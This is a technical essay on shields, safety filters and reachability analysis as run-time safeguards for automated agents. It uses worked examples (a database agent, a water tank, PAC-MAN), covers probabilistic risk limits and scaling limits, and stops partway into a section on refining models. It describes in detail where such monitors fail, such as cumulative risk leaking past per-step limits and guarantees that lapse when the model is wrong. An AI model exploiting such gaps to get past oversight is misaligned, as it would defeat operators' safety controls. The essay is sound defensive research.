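# Can shields and reachability analysis protect agents in open-ended environments?

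## What do shields and reachability analysis compute?

Shields and reachability analysis are methods for keeping an automated agent safe by calculating where its actions could lead before it takes them. Both need a model of the agent's environment and a definition of failure. Reachability analysis computes which states a system can reach, or be pushed into by outside forces, from a given starting point. A shield uses the model at run time to block or replace the agent's unsafe actions. Control engineers use a similar component called a safety filter, which overrides a machine's controller when the machine nears a state from which failure is unavoidable.

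Shields come from formal methods, the part of computer science concerned with proving properties of systems. Researchers first built them for reactive systems, meaning hardware and software that respond continuously to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied them to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, and will try harmful ones along the way. Safety filters come from control theory and use mathematics from the 1950s that describes games between a controller and its surroundings. Researchers developed both methods on problems with few variables, such as a drone on a grid, a water tank or a car on a track. Nobody has described the surroundings of a web-browsing agent or a household robot in a few variables. Whether the methods can protect such agents depends on what they compute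 and what they assume.

According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the basic problem of safety-critical control is that an action can break no rule when the agent takes it, yet lead to a state where nobody can prevent a catastrophe. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to slow down long before the edge, so a monitor that reacts only once the car is falling is useless.

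### States, moves and rules

A state records everything the model tracks at one moment. An action is something the agent can do in that state. An environment move is anything that happens next outside the agent's control, such as a gust of wind, another driver's turn, or a hardware fault. The specification lists the unsafe states. It can also forbid sequences of events, such as closing a valve less than three seconds after opening it. Standard techniques translate such a rule into a small automaton that records as much of the past as the rule needs, and attach it to the model. Breaking the rule then means entering an unsafe state, so the rest of the computation deals only with states.

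When the environment's moves come with probabilities, the model is a Markov decision process. For every state and action, it gives a probability distribution over the next state that doesn't depend on earlier states or actions. Reinforcement learning uses the same model with rewards added. A shield ignores the rewards, so one shield can serve agents with different goals.

Often the probabilities are unknown, or the guarantee must hold through any amount of bad luck. In either case, we can drop the probabilities and treat the environment as an opponent who may pick any outcome the model contains. This turns the Markov decision process into a two-player game.

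### The safety game

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview for *Communications of the ACM*, call a state dangerous if the environment can make a visit to an unsafe state unavoidable, whatever the agent does. The procedure for finding the dangerous states runs backwards from failure:

1. Begin with the set of unsafe states.
2. Go through every state outside the set. If, for each action the agent has there, the environment has some answer that lands in the set, add the state.
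3. Repeat until a full pass adds nothing.

The remaining states form the safe set, called the winning region in papers on games. From any of them, the agent has at least one action that keeps it in the safe set however the environment responds. The shield permits exactly these actions. At run time it needs to check only one step ahead, because the backward passes have already labeled each state by whether the agent can stay safe from there.

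In the overview's running example, a delivery drone crosses a grid of buildings, and wind can push it off course. A cell beside a building is dangerous because the wind can turn either a northward or an eastward move into a collision. The next two passes mark cells further out.

### A database agent, worked through

Suppose a software agent administers a database, and the model tracks two facts: whether the live data exists, and whether a backup is absent, half-made or complete. That makes six states. The agent has six actions: start backup, finish backup, delete live volume, restore, purge backup and wait. Restoring copies a complete backup onto a fresh live volume, and purging removes any backup, complete or half-made. An action that does not apply, such as finishing a backup nobody started, changes nothing, like waiting.

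After each action the environment moves, and the disk holding the live data either fails or doesn't. A failure destroys the live data but doesn't affect the backup, which is stored elsewhere. A state is unsafe if the live data is gone and there is no complete backup.

The procedure begins with two unsafe states, in which the live data is gone and the backup is absent or half-made. On the first pass, it checks the other four states. When there is live data but no backup, every action can lead to an unsafe state. Even if the agent starts a backup, the disk can fail straight afterwards and leave only half a backup, so the procedure adds this state to the unsafe set.

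With live data and a half-made backup, five of the six actions lose in the same way. The sixth, finishing the backup, is safe because a complete backup would then be in place if a failure occurred. One safe action is enough to keep a state out of the set, so this state stays out. The two states with a complete backup also stay out, because the agent can wait.

The second pass checks whether the newly added state requires adding any others. It adds none, because finishing is still safe when the backup is half-made, and waiting is still safe once it is complete. Nothing changes, so the procedure stops.

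| Live data | Backup | Status | The shield allows | The shield blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exists | complete | safe | everything else, including delete live volume | purge backup |
| gone | complete | safe | everything else, including restore | purge backup |
| exists | half-made | safe | finish backup | the other five |
| exists | absent | dangerous | nothing | all six |
| gone | half-made | unsafe | | |
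| gone | absent | unsafe | | |

The top row shows the benefit of looking ahead. Purging an old backup sounds routine and breaks no rule at that point, since the live data is still there. The shield blocks it because one disk failure could then cause total loss. The shield allows the agent to delete the live volume, which sounds more dangerous, because the agent can restore it. A filter that only looked for dangerous-sounding verbs would wrongly allow the purge and block the deletion.

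Alshiekh and colleagues computed a less obvious example for a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows out at up to 1 litre a second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second while a valve is open. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. Combining these rules with a coarse model of the tank gave a game of 602 states, and the resulting shield prevents the valve from being opened when the level is above 93 litres. This limit was not written into the specification, but follows from it and the model because an open valve can add six litres in the three seconds before it may be closed.

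Their paper also proves that such a shield interferes as little as possible. Every action it blocks would carry a real chance of a violation in some environment consistent with the model, however the agent behaved afterwards. Permissiveness usually means how many of the truly safe actions a shield leaves available, and in the worst-case setting a shield can be both fully safe and fully permissive.

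The fourth row of the table shows the drawback of planning for the worst case. Every new database starts with live data and no backup, and the worst-case shield is useless in that state because it treats an unlikely disk failure the same as a certain one.

### Allowing a little risk

Using probabilities makes these methods less strict than worst-case analysis, but it requires choosing a horizon, the number of steps to look ahead. Könighofer and colleagues point out that over unlimited time even a very improbable event happens eventually, so a probabilistic shield with no horizon would be almost as strict as a worst-case one. They suggest mission length or battery life as a natural limit.

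Write $x(s,h)$ for the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps from state $s$. It equals 1 if $s$ is already unsafe. It equals 0 if $s$ is not unsafe and no steps remain. Otherwise

$$x(s,h) = \min_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; x(s',h-1),$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The sum is the risk of taking $a$ now and then behaving as safely as possible. The shield allows $a$ if that risk is at most a chosen limit $\varepsilon$.

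Suppose the database's disk has a 0.1% chance of failing after each action, $\varepsilon$ is also 0.1%, and the shield looks ten steps ahead. If the data is live and has no backup, the shield allows the agent to start one now. This carries a 0.1% risk, because the disk may fail before the next step completes the backup. The shield blocks waiting, which carries a risk of almost 0.2% because the agent runs the same risk again before a backup can be complete. Purging a complete backup also carries a risk of almost 0.2%, so the shield blocks that too. With a one-step horizon, the calculated risk of purging would be 0.1% and the shield would allow it, because the calculation would leave out the risk in later steps.

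The agent can now work with the new database, but risk can accumulate while it delays finishing a backup. Waiting with a half-made backup carries a risk of exactly 0.1%, because the agent could finish the backup on the next step, so the shield allows it. If the disk survives, the agent is back in the same state, the calculation gives 0.1% again, and the shield allows another wait. An agent that waits 1,000 times loses the data with probability $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, about 63%, even though each decision was within the limit.

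Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this with an example in which a risky action fails 10% of the time and the specification allows a 10% risk of failure over four steps. A policy that takes the action once complies, but their shield permits the action at every step, and taking it four times raises the risk to about 34%. They consider refusing the action to any agent that has already used it, but such schemes tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and they penalise agents for past risks that did not lead to failure. They also consider always refusing the action, but in other environments this would leave no permitted action even where safe policies exist. They settle for applying the limit afresh at each step.

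*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the same, and gives tractability as the reason for ignoring past risk. The earlier *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) compares each action's risk with that of the safest action available. With its parameter $\delta$ at 0.5, the shield allows an action that carries at most twice the minimum risk. The limit is relative because in some states every action is risky, and an absolute limit would block them all. This rule does not cap the total risk either.

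Poor design only partly explains the leak. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that when the tolerated risk is strictly between zero and one, in some environments no shield can both keep every agent within the limit and avoid interfering with agents that already comply. The paper's counterexample has five states. Chance sends the agent to one of two places with equal probability, and in each place it can take a harmless action or a fatal one. The tolerated risk is 50%, so an agent that would take the fatal action in only one place is within the limit, while an agent that would take it in both is certain to fail. The shield observes what the agent does in one place but not what it would have done in the other. If the shield blocks the fatal action in either place, it interferes with a compliant agent that would take it only there. If it allows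 the action in both places, it fails to stop the agent that would take it in both.

A shield can keep a running total of the risk an agent takes. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield that adds up how much riskier each choice so far was than the safest one, weighted by the probability of the path taken. Once the total exceeds the budget, the shield allows only the safest actions. In the database example with a total budget of 0.1%, waiting once while a backup is half-made uses up the whole budget, so the shield blocks a second wait. The shield is optimistic because it assumes that the agent would have behaved perfectly on every branch that chance did not take, so the total risk can still exceed the budget. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those branches and guarantees that the total stays within the budget, but in Heck and colleagues' experiments it permitted the same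 actions as a worst-case shield.

They also build shields from logs of past behaviour, adding a permitted choice only after checking that the total stays within the limit. In the experiments, these shields were safe and much more permissive, but they need large sets of recorded histories. For an agent that runs for thousands of steps, checking the total matters much more than the exact value of $\varepsilon$.

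Tolerating a small risk can still be worthwhile. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone on a grid where wind displaced it with 5% probability. They used a horizon of 20 steps and risk limits of 0%, 3% and 5%. The zero-risk shield sent the drone the long way round a building. With the 3% and 5% limits, the drone flew between the buildings. It also learned faster and earned more reward than it did with the zero-risk shield or no shield. This result comes from one small grid world, so it offers little guidance on how to set the limit elsewhere.

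### The continuous version

A backup is complete or it is not. A car's position and speed vary smoothly, and there it helps to know by how much a state is safe. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability replaces the label on each state with a number. In discrete time, as in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), the number satisfies

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\, l(x),\; \max_{u}\, \min_{d}\, V\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \Big\}.$$

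Here $x$ is the state and $u$ is the control, the continuous counterpart of an action. The disturbance $d$, which stays within fixed bounds, stands for everything the controller does not choose, such as a gust or a patch of ice. The function $f$ gives the next state. The margin $l(x)$ measures how far the system is from failure now, and is negative if it has already failed. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these methods, says the margin is typically a signed distance. The value $V(x)$ is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbance is as bad as possible. Taking the minimum with $l(x)$ ensures that $V(x)$ is negative if the system has already failed, even if its margin would later recover.

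The maximum over $u$ is deliberately placed outside the minimum over $d$, so the disturbance can respond to the control already chosen. This order is cautious because it gives the disturbance what *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes as an informational advantage.

In the car and cliff example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 40 metres to stop. When the car is 30 metres from the edge, $l$ is +30 and nothing has gone wrong, but $V$ is −10 because even full braking would stop it 10 metres past the edge. If ice can reduce the braking to as little as 4 metres per second every second, the worst-case stopping distance grows to 50 metres. For a car 45 metres from the edge, $V$ then falls from +5 on a dry road to −5.

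The safe set consists of the states where $V$ is zero or more. If $l$ is +1 on acceptable states and −1 on unsafe ones, applying the equation repeatedly from $V = l$ is the same as solving the safety game. In the database example, the value of the state with live data and no backup changes from +1 to −1 on the first pass, and no other state's value changes.

Control papers usually describe the complement of the safe set. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) defines the backward reachable tube as the set of states from which the disturbance can force a failure within a given time, even if the controller acts optimally. An older overview, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), distinguishes the tube from the reachable set, which covers failure at exactly the end of that time. Safety analysis should use the tube because it also includes earlier failures, such as a car leaving the road and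 returning before the time ends.

The safety filter lets the ordinary controller's command through if the next state would have a value of at least zero, assuming the worst disturbance if the model includes disturbances. Otherwise, it replaces the command with the control that has the highest safety value. Wang and colleagues illustrate the disturbance-free case with a car on a race track, whose state consists of two position coordinates, heading, speed and turning rate. The safe region shrinks inwards from the track's edge as the car's speed rises.

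They also note that a filter that switches abruptly can make the motion jerky when the ordinary controller keeps pushing towards the boundary. Filters built on control barrier functions, a related family of safety conditions, avoid this by solving a small optimisation problem at each cycle to find the acceptable command nearest to the controller's own. However, there is no general method for finding a barrier function, and the safe set it certifies is often smaller than the true safe set.

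### Before or after the agent chooses

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the action the agent chooses and replaces it if it is unsafe. When a backup is half finished, a pre-shield would give the database agent only one option, "finish backup". A post-shield would let the agent choose "wait" but replace it with "finish backup".

Pre-shields and post-shields permit the same actions, and Heck and colleagues describe how to convert one into the other. The pre-shield's list contains every action the post-shield would leave unchanged. Converting a pre-shield into a post-shield only requires a rule for choosing what to substitute for a blocked action.

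Pre-shields and post-shields differ more in practice. A pre-shield needs an agent that can accept a list of forbidden actions, which several standard learning algorithms can do. A post-shield can be added to a trained agent without retraining it, and Alshiekh and colleagues stress that the agent needs no information about the shield. During training, though, replacing the agent's actions can slow exploration and obscure which action earned a reward, so Könighofer and colleagues advise crediting the reward to the action that the shield executed. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent submits a ranked list of actions and the shield executes the first safe one. Both kinds of shield must stay on after training because the agent may not have learned to avoid the actions they blocked.

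### What every guarantee assumes

Könighofer and colleagues state that a shield's guarantees are always relative to its model, and that a shield cannot avert a danger the model fails to capture. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, if the environment does something the model excludes, the game enters a "paradise state", which counts as a win for the agent from then on. The game needs some such convention because no strategy can cover moves outside its rules, but the guarantee no longer holds once the model proves wrong. If the database's backup sat on the same disk as the live data, one failure would destroy both and none of the six states would be safe, yet a shield computed from the original model would still allow the agent to delete the live volume. Deciding which facts a simplified model must keep is itself a hard problem.

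The shield also has to observe the state. If a backup program reports "complete" after writing a corrupt file, the shield looks up the wrong row of the table. If designers know that the shield can't fully observe the state, they can compute a cautious shield that permits only actions that are safe in every state the system might be in. For example, if the database shield could not tell a half-made backup from a complete one, it would permit only "finish backup". Könighofer and colleagues warn that computing policies for models with hidden state is hard or even undecidable.

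The specification has to cover every harm the shield should prevent. The database shield allows the agent to delete the live volume whenever a full backup exists, because its specification doesn't account for customers losing service during the restore. Designing a shield to interfere as little as possible makes such gaps worse, because the shield then allows everything its specification doesn't rule out.

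The computation has to finish in the time available. The backward passes take time proportional to the size of the game, which grows quickly because each added variable multiplies the number of states.

Finally, a safe action has to exist. Könighofer and colleagues write that if none does, it is formally impossible to compute a shield, and the practical answer is to lower the requirements. For a system that leaves the safe set at run time, they recommend a fallback action chosen in advance, such as braking or landing. A database with no backup has no equivalent fallback, since waiting leaves it as exposed as before.

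## How large an environment can they handle?

The database agent in the last section had six states. Adding a second database of the same kind makes 36, because the shield has to consider every pairing. Twelve databases make $6^{12}$, or about 2.2 billion, which is roughly the limit of exact computation today. Könighofer and colleagues say the best shields in 2025 can handle billions of states, but that real applications may require far more. A billion states correspond to about 30 independent yes-or-no facts, since $2^{30}$ is 1.07 billion. A folder of 1,000 files, each of which may or may not exist, has $2^{1000}$ states, a 302-digit number, even ignoring what the files contain. Researchers call this growth state-space explosion.

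Continuous systems become too large to analyze with far fewer variables than discrete ones. The standard way to solve the Hamilton-Jacobi equation is to lay a grid over the state space and store the value $V$ at every grid point. With 100 points in each of six dimensions, the grid has $10^{12}$ points. At four bytes per point, that takes four terabytes, and the solver has to update every value repeatedly. A full model of a drone usually has twelve variables (position, orientation and the rate of change of each), which would need $10^{24}$ points at the same resolution.

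Searching forward from the present state avoids listing every state, but there can be too many action sequences to check. A web page with 200 clickable elements allows $200^5 = 3.2 \times 10^{11}$ sequences of five clicks, which would take almost four days to check at a million per second. Free text would add vastly more sequences. Many sequences end in the same state, such as ticking two boxes in either order, so a good search does less work than this, though how much less depends on the site.

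Raw counts can also overstate how hard an environment is to handle. A binary decision diagram stores a set of states as a compressed formula instead of a list. The set of states in which at least one of the 1,000 files exists has $2^{1000} - 1$ members, but its diagram needs only about 1,000 nodes. Other sets have no small diagram, so "billions" is a rule of thumb based on what people have managed, not a strict limit.

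### Leaving things out and splitting the rest

The simplest way to shrink the state space is to drop whatever cannot affect safety. In the arcade game PAC-MAN, the player eats dots in a maze and loses if a ghost catches it. Each dot is either eaten or not, so each one doubles the number of states, but the dots don't affect whether a ghost can reach the player. By dropping them, Jansen and colleagues cut one maze from about $10^{50}$ states to about $10^{12}$, which is equivalent to removing about 126 yes-or-no facts.

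Somebody has to know that the dots are harmless, and in an arcade game the rules settle it. On a working computer, a file that nobody has opened for a year may be the one that tonight's clean-up script reads. (How to tell what a simplified model must keep is the subject of the next section.)

A model of $10^{12}$ states was still too large, so Jansen and colleagues split it. They treated each ghost separately and, for each situation in which the player has to choose, built a model of the next ten steps with roughly a million states. The largest maze had four ghosts and required 269,426 checks of these smaller models, which took about five and a half hours on a single processor core.

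The shield helped less as the number of ghosts increased. With one ghost, the shielded learner won 84% of its training games and the unshielded learner won 4%. With two ghosts, the figures were 40% and 4%, and with three, 7% and 1%. With four ghosts, neither learner won any games, although the shield still raised the average score. Jansen and colleagues blame the ten-step horizon, which they say is too short to keep the player from being encircled.

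I suspect splitting has a fault of its own here, and a corridor with a ghost at each end makes it visible.

When the player is in a corridor between two ghosts, a calculation that considers only the left-hand ghost finds an escape to the right, and one that considers only the right-hand ghost finds an escape to the left. Combining the two results cannot reveal that no single route escapes both ghosts. Software has many similar cases. If a separate model covers each copy of some data, deleting either copy looks safe because the other exists.

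*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) repairs this fault for a robot that discovers obstacles as it drives. The robot sees only a small square around itself, which a coarse grid divides into 400 cells. Any combination of cells may hold obstacles, so there are $2^{400}$ possible specifications, far too many to prepare for one by one. Instead, the method computes one shield per cell in advance, which took between 3 and 19 minutes depending on how fine the grid was. When the robot sees which cells are occupied, the program keeps only the actions that the shields for those cells all permit. This can leave a state with no permitted action, as in the corridor. The program therefore removes such states, then any states that can no longer avoid them, and so on until nothing changes.

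This adaptation took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than computing a new shield from scratch. But the vehicle in the model moves in steps of a tenth of a second, so a real robot would often have to slow down or wait. The robot also has to treat everything beyond its view as unsafe, and it keeps using the old shield until a new one covers its position. The safety proof assumes that obstacles stand still, and in the simulations the robot sometimes got stuck. Web agents face a more basic problem, because dynamic shields handle changes in what is forbidden but not changes in the model itself, and a new website changes the model by adding buttons with new effects.

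### Looking only at what is near

An agent never visits most of the states in its model, so computing a shield for all of them in advance wastes effort. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues compute the shield while the agent runs, and only for states it could soon reach. They tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, on maps made of corridors. A snake can choose its direction only at crossings, so while it travels down a corridor, the shield calculates the risk of each turn at the next crossing, allowing for everything the other snake might do in the meantime.

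Up to a horizon of 17 steps, every computation finished within a second. Near 30 steps, the average rose above ten seconds and the worst cases took minutes. Lengthening the snakes from 10 to 15 hardly changed the time, even though the total number of states grows exponentially with their length. Computation time thus depends much less on the size of the whole world, but it now grows exponentially with the horizon.

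Snake suits the method because 17 steps contain only a few real choices. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues warn that online shielding would probably fail where the agent must make a decision in every state, since there would be almost no time to compute and the local models would grow too large. A web page comes close to that case. With 200 options at each step, 17 steps allow about $10^{39}$ sequences. The method also has no upper limit on computing time, so the agent must be able to wait, which is usually possible when filling in a form but may not be when bidding in an auction.

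A shield that looks only a few steps ahead can miss harm that arrives later. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021), Giacobbe and colleagues used the game emulator as the model and searched five steps ahead. With this shield and no further training, two kinds of trained agent fully satisfied the paper's "shallow" properties, those where a violation soon follows the mistake. But one property of Bowling would need a search hundreds of frames ahead. An Atari joystick offers up to 18 actions, which makes about 1.9 million sequences over five steps and about $10^{125}$ over a hundred. Office software has many sources of long delay, such as a scheduled job that runs at midnight or a certificate that expires in March.

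### Data without a fixed size

Prices, balances and dates can take too many values to list. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that tracks comparisons between values instead of listing every value. LTL, or linear temporal logic, is a standard language for rules about sequences of events, and a "theory" here is a body of mathematics such as integer arithmetic.

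In the running example, the environment supplies a whole number $x$ at each step and the system answers with a number $y$. Under the first rule, if $x$ is below 10, $y$ must be above 9 at the next step. Under the second, if $x$ is 10 or more, $y$ must not exceed $x$. Suppose $x$ is 5 and then 10, and the agent answers the 10 with 11. The first rule requires this answer to be above 9 and the second requires it to be at most 10, so the shield replaces 11 with 10, the only whole number that satisfies both.

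The rules contain three comparisons, so there are eight possible patterns of true and false. For any $x$, the shield needs only the set of patterns the system can still produce by choosing $y$. In the example, the infinitely many values of $x$ fall into three classes. Solving an ordinary finite game over these classes shows which pattern is safe, and an arithmetic solver then finds a value of $y$ that produces it. The solver can also look for the safe value closest to the one the agent proposed.

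On 13 specifications from earlier work, the new method took an average of 0.157 milliseconds to produce an output, compared with 0.557 for the older method. The size of the numbers no longer matters, but the number of comparisons does, because ten comparisons have 1,024 possible patterns of true and false. The method also needs a theory in which a computer can settle the logical questions that the translation raises. Linear integer arithmetic qualifies, as do some rules about arrays. Rodríguez and colleagues note that, for efficiency, people usually don't compute the most permissive shield, so the shield will override some harmless actions.

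*Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) is about how to show designers why a set of rules has no shield. Of all the remedies, this one fits office software best, because a rule like "never pay out more than the balance" is a single comparison however large the sums are. The method can't help with a rule like "never send a misleading email", which doesn't compare numbers.

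Even a fast shield adds computation at every step. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured this overhead in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using small neural networks that steer a simulated agent around obstacles. They trained more than 250 networks and examined the five best. None of the five had collided in 100 random trials, but formal verification found inputs on which each would collide. A shield of the kind just described removed the collisions. It overrode only about 5% to 11% of actions, but its overhead was 31 to 40 times.

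Their remedy is to prove in advance where the network behaves safely and call the shield only elsewhere. This isn't feasible for a language-model agent because, as Corsi, Amir and colleagues acknowledge, it isn't clear how to verify large language models. It would also matter less there, since a language model takes so long to choose an action that an extra millisecond from the shield would hardly be noticeable.

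### Learned approximations

The remedies so far start from a model that somebody has written down or can run. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) instead uses a neural network, DreamerV2, that learns a model from play. DreamerV2 compresses each screen into a short code, called a latent state, and predicts how the code will change. Before an action goes ahead, the shield simulates possible futures in this model and estimates how likely they are to break the safety rule. If the risk is too high, a backup policy trained to keep expected harm low takes over. Other networks, called safety critics, estimate the harm that would occur after the simulated futures end. If their estimates are good, they address the Bowling problem without a longer search.

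Sampling has one great attraction, which is that its cost doesn't depend on the number of states. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, estimating a probability to within $\eta$ with confidence $1-\beta$ takes at most about

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\beta)}{2\eta^2}$$

independent simulations. For an error of five percentage points at 95% confidence, that is 738, whether the world has a thousand states or $2^{1000}$. For an error of a tenth of a percentage point it is 1.8 million, so rare disasters remain expensive to detect. The formula covers only the luck of the draw. If the learned model has never seen a certain kind of accident, a million simulated futures may all leave it out.

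DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, does something similar for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. It replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and outputs the value $V$. The network is trained to reduce how much its output violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at randomly chosen states. Memory depends on how complicated $V$ is instead of growing a hundredfold with each dimension. Bansal and Tomlin solved a nine-dimensional problem with three vehicles avoiding one another, for which a grid with 100 points per dimension would need $10^{18}$ cells.

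The network can be wrong, though, and a small error near the boundary of the safe set can make a dangerous state look safe. Lin and Bansal later added statistical checks that draw random states from the learned safe set, simulate the learned controller from each, and shrink the set if too many runs fail. In the simplest version, simulations from 14,000 random states produce no failures. If more than 0.1% of the set were unsafe, the chance of that result would be below one in a million.

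This is a statement about states drawn at random. An agent that pursues a goal does not visit states at random, and it may spend most of its time in the bad 0.1%. The check also needs a simulator, and DeepReach needs equations of motion. Going from six dimensions to nine or ten is a real gain for vehicles. It does little for a browser, where nobody has the equations. (Filters that learn the state itself from camera images come up in the section on homes.)

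### Limits that faster computers do not remove

A question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every case of it correctly, however long it runs. The classic example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. An undecidability proof rules out any method that is both exact and fully general, but conservative methods are still possible. These block any action they cannot prove safe, so they sometimes block harmless ones.

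Reachability is undecidable for many systems that combine smooth motion with sudden switches, such as a bouncing ball with complicated physics. The tool *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) builds shields for such systems by dividing the state space into cells and testing a finite number of sample states in each. This makes the tool fully automatic and very general, but it is not strictly conservative because it can miss a bad state that lies between the samples.

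**Access rights.** The most relevant proof for software agents is in *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976), which describes a computer's permissions as a table. The table has a row for each user or program, a column for each user, program or file, and cells that list rights such as "read" or "own". A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, rows or columns. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell that did not have it.

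They proved that no algorithm can answer this for every system, by making the table imitate a Turing machine, a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

1. Each square of tape used so far becomes a user. A right in the cell where that user's row meets its own column stands for the symbol on the square.
2. The right "own" links each user to the next, which records the order of the squares.
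3. One more right marks the square the machine is reading and stands for the machine's internal state.
4. Each instruction of the machine becomes a command. The command checks for the right state and symbol, swaps in the new symbol, and moves the state marker to the neighbouring user.
5. When the machine runs off the end of the used tape, a command creates a new user with a blank symbol.

The commands can now only replay the machine's run. The right that stands for "halted" appears in the table exactly when the machine halts, so a general method for predicting leaks would also solve the halting problem.

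The proof does not apply to some restricted systems. If no command can create users or files, the table stays finite and a search must end, though it may take impractically long. The question is also decidable if each command performs only one elementary change, because simulating one instruction of the machine takes several changes at once. In the take-grant model, where rights spread only by a few fixed rules, the question can be answered in time proportional to the size of the system. The proof relies on the ability to create new users or objects, which an agent has if it can open accounts, issue access tokens and start new virtual machines. The later section on restricting the environment covers what people can check about real access policies.

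**Code.** Rice's theorem (1953) limits what can be checked about the programs an agent writes and runs. For any property of what programs compute, as opposed to how their text looks, no algorithm can decide whether every program has it, unless all programs do or none do. A similar argument applies to side effects, such as whether a script will ever delete the live database. Given any program, one can write a script that runs it in isolation and then deletes the database. The script deletes the database if and only if the program halts, so a checker that could always predict the deletion would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

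Real computers have finite memory, so whether a script will ever delete a database is decidable in principle, but one gigabyte has $2^{8,000,000,000}$ possible contents, which is too many to check. A time limit helps more. If the system kills every script after a minute, a trial run on a copy shows whether the script deletes the database in that time, as long as the copy has the same inputs, clock and network replies as the original. A conservative shield can skip the prediction and run every script under an account that has no right to delete the database, but this also blocks scripts that have a good reason to delete it.

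**Hidden state.** Planning with hidden state can be undecidable because the agent has to act on a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in. Even two hidden states allow infinitely many beliefs, and each observation can produce a new one, so the table of situations may never be complete. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 2003 that no algorithm can decide in general whether an agent with unlimited time to act has a plan that reaches a goal with more than a given probability.

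A fixed horizon makes the problem decidable again, because only finitely many histories fit into it. Dropping the probabilities and tracking only the set of states the system might be in also makes it decidable. Six states have 63 such sets, which is easy to handle, but a billion states have about $2^{1,000,000,000}$. Könighofer and colleagues report that conservative shields work under partial observation on non-trivial examples.

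Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that if a monitor watches a program step by step and can stop it before a violation, the monitor can enforce only safety properties. These are rules where every violation happens at a definite moment in a single run. "Every customer eventually gets a refund" is not a safety property, because however long a customer has waited, the refund may still come.

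Shields can do a little more than Schneider's monitors, because they have a model of what comes next and can replace an action as well as stop it. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone that should eventually reach its destination. A shield can keep that goal possible by stopping the drone from draining its battery first. This is enough to get the drone there if the agent tries every permitted action now and then. Otherwise the shield has to force the drone to set off at some point, which may always be too early because the drone might have left by itself a moment later.

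Secrecy is harder still, because a rule like "The password must not influence anything the agent publishes" is about several runs at once. If an agent posts a message at 9:05, you can't tell from the log of that run whether it would have posted at 9:00 had the password been different. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example of forbidding a program to send anything after it has read a certain file. This stops the leak, but an agent under such a rule could never answer a customer's complaint after reading it.

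## What must a simplified model keep?

The rules of PAC-MAN let Jansen and colleagues drop the dots from their model. Without such rules, whoever simplifies a model needs another way to tell which facts are safe to leave out. Formal methods offers a precise, easily stated test, but it is hard to pass for most of the software an agent would use.

### When safety in the small model carries over

An abstraction is a smaller model in which one state stands for many real ones. Write $\alpha(s)$ for the abstract state that stands for the real state $s$. A shield computed on the abstraction protects the real system if three conditions hold:

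1. If $s$ is unsafe, so is $\alpha(s)$.
2. Real states that share an abstract state offer the agent the same actions.
3. If action $a$ can take the real system from $s$ to $s'$, then $a$ can take the abstraction from $\alpha(s)$ to $\alpha(s')$.

An abstraction that meets these conditions is sound. Suppose the shield permits $a$ in the abstract state $\alpha(s)$. Then every outcome of $a$ in the small model lies in that model's safe set. Every real outcome has a counterpart among those outcomes, so the real system also reaches a state whose counterpart is safe. The shield permits at least one action there, and the agent can take it because merged states offer the same actions. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

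*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a result of this kind for environments whose probabilities are uncertain. The designer gives a set of possible probabilities instead of exact ones, and the shield is sound for every choice from that set.

The conditions allow a small model to give the environment moves it doesn't really have, but not to give the agent moves the agent lacks. Extra environment moves make the shield guard against events that never happen, whereas extra agent moves can make it permit unsafe actions. For example, if a designer merges two databases in the model and only one of them can be restored, the shield could let the agent delete the other one because the model treats both as restorable.

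An over-approximation is an abstraction that includes every real behaviour and some impossible ones, which makes the shield less permissive. In the water-tank example of Alshiekh and colleagues, the level may stay constant for a second, but the model also allows it to rise, so the shield has to act as if it will. An under-approximation omits some real behaviour. This error is much harder to notice because nothing looks wrong until there is an accident, whereas people notice when an over-approximation leaves the agent stuck.

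A simplified model can merge two real states without changing any safety verdict if each action leads from both to the same abstract states, and either both are unsafe or neither is. For example, it can merge two PAC-MAN screens that differ only in their dots.

### Refining a model after a false alarm

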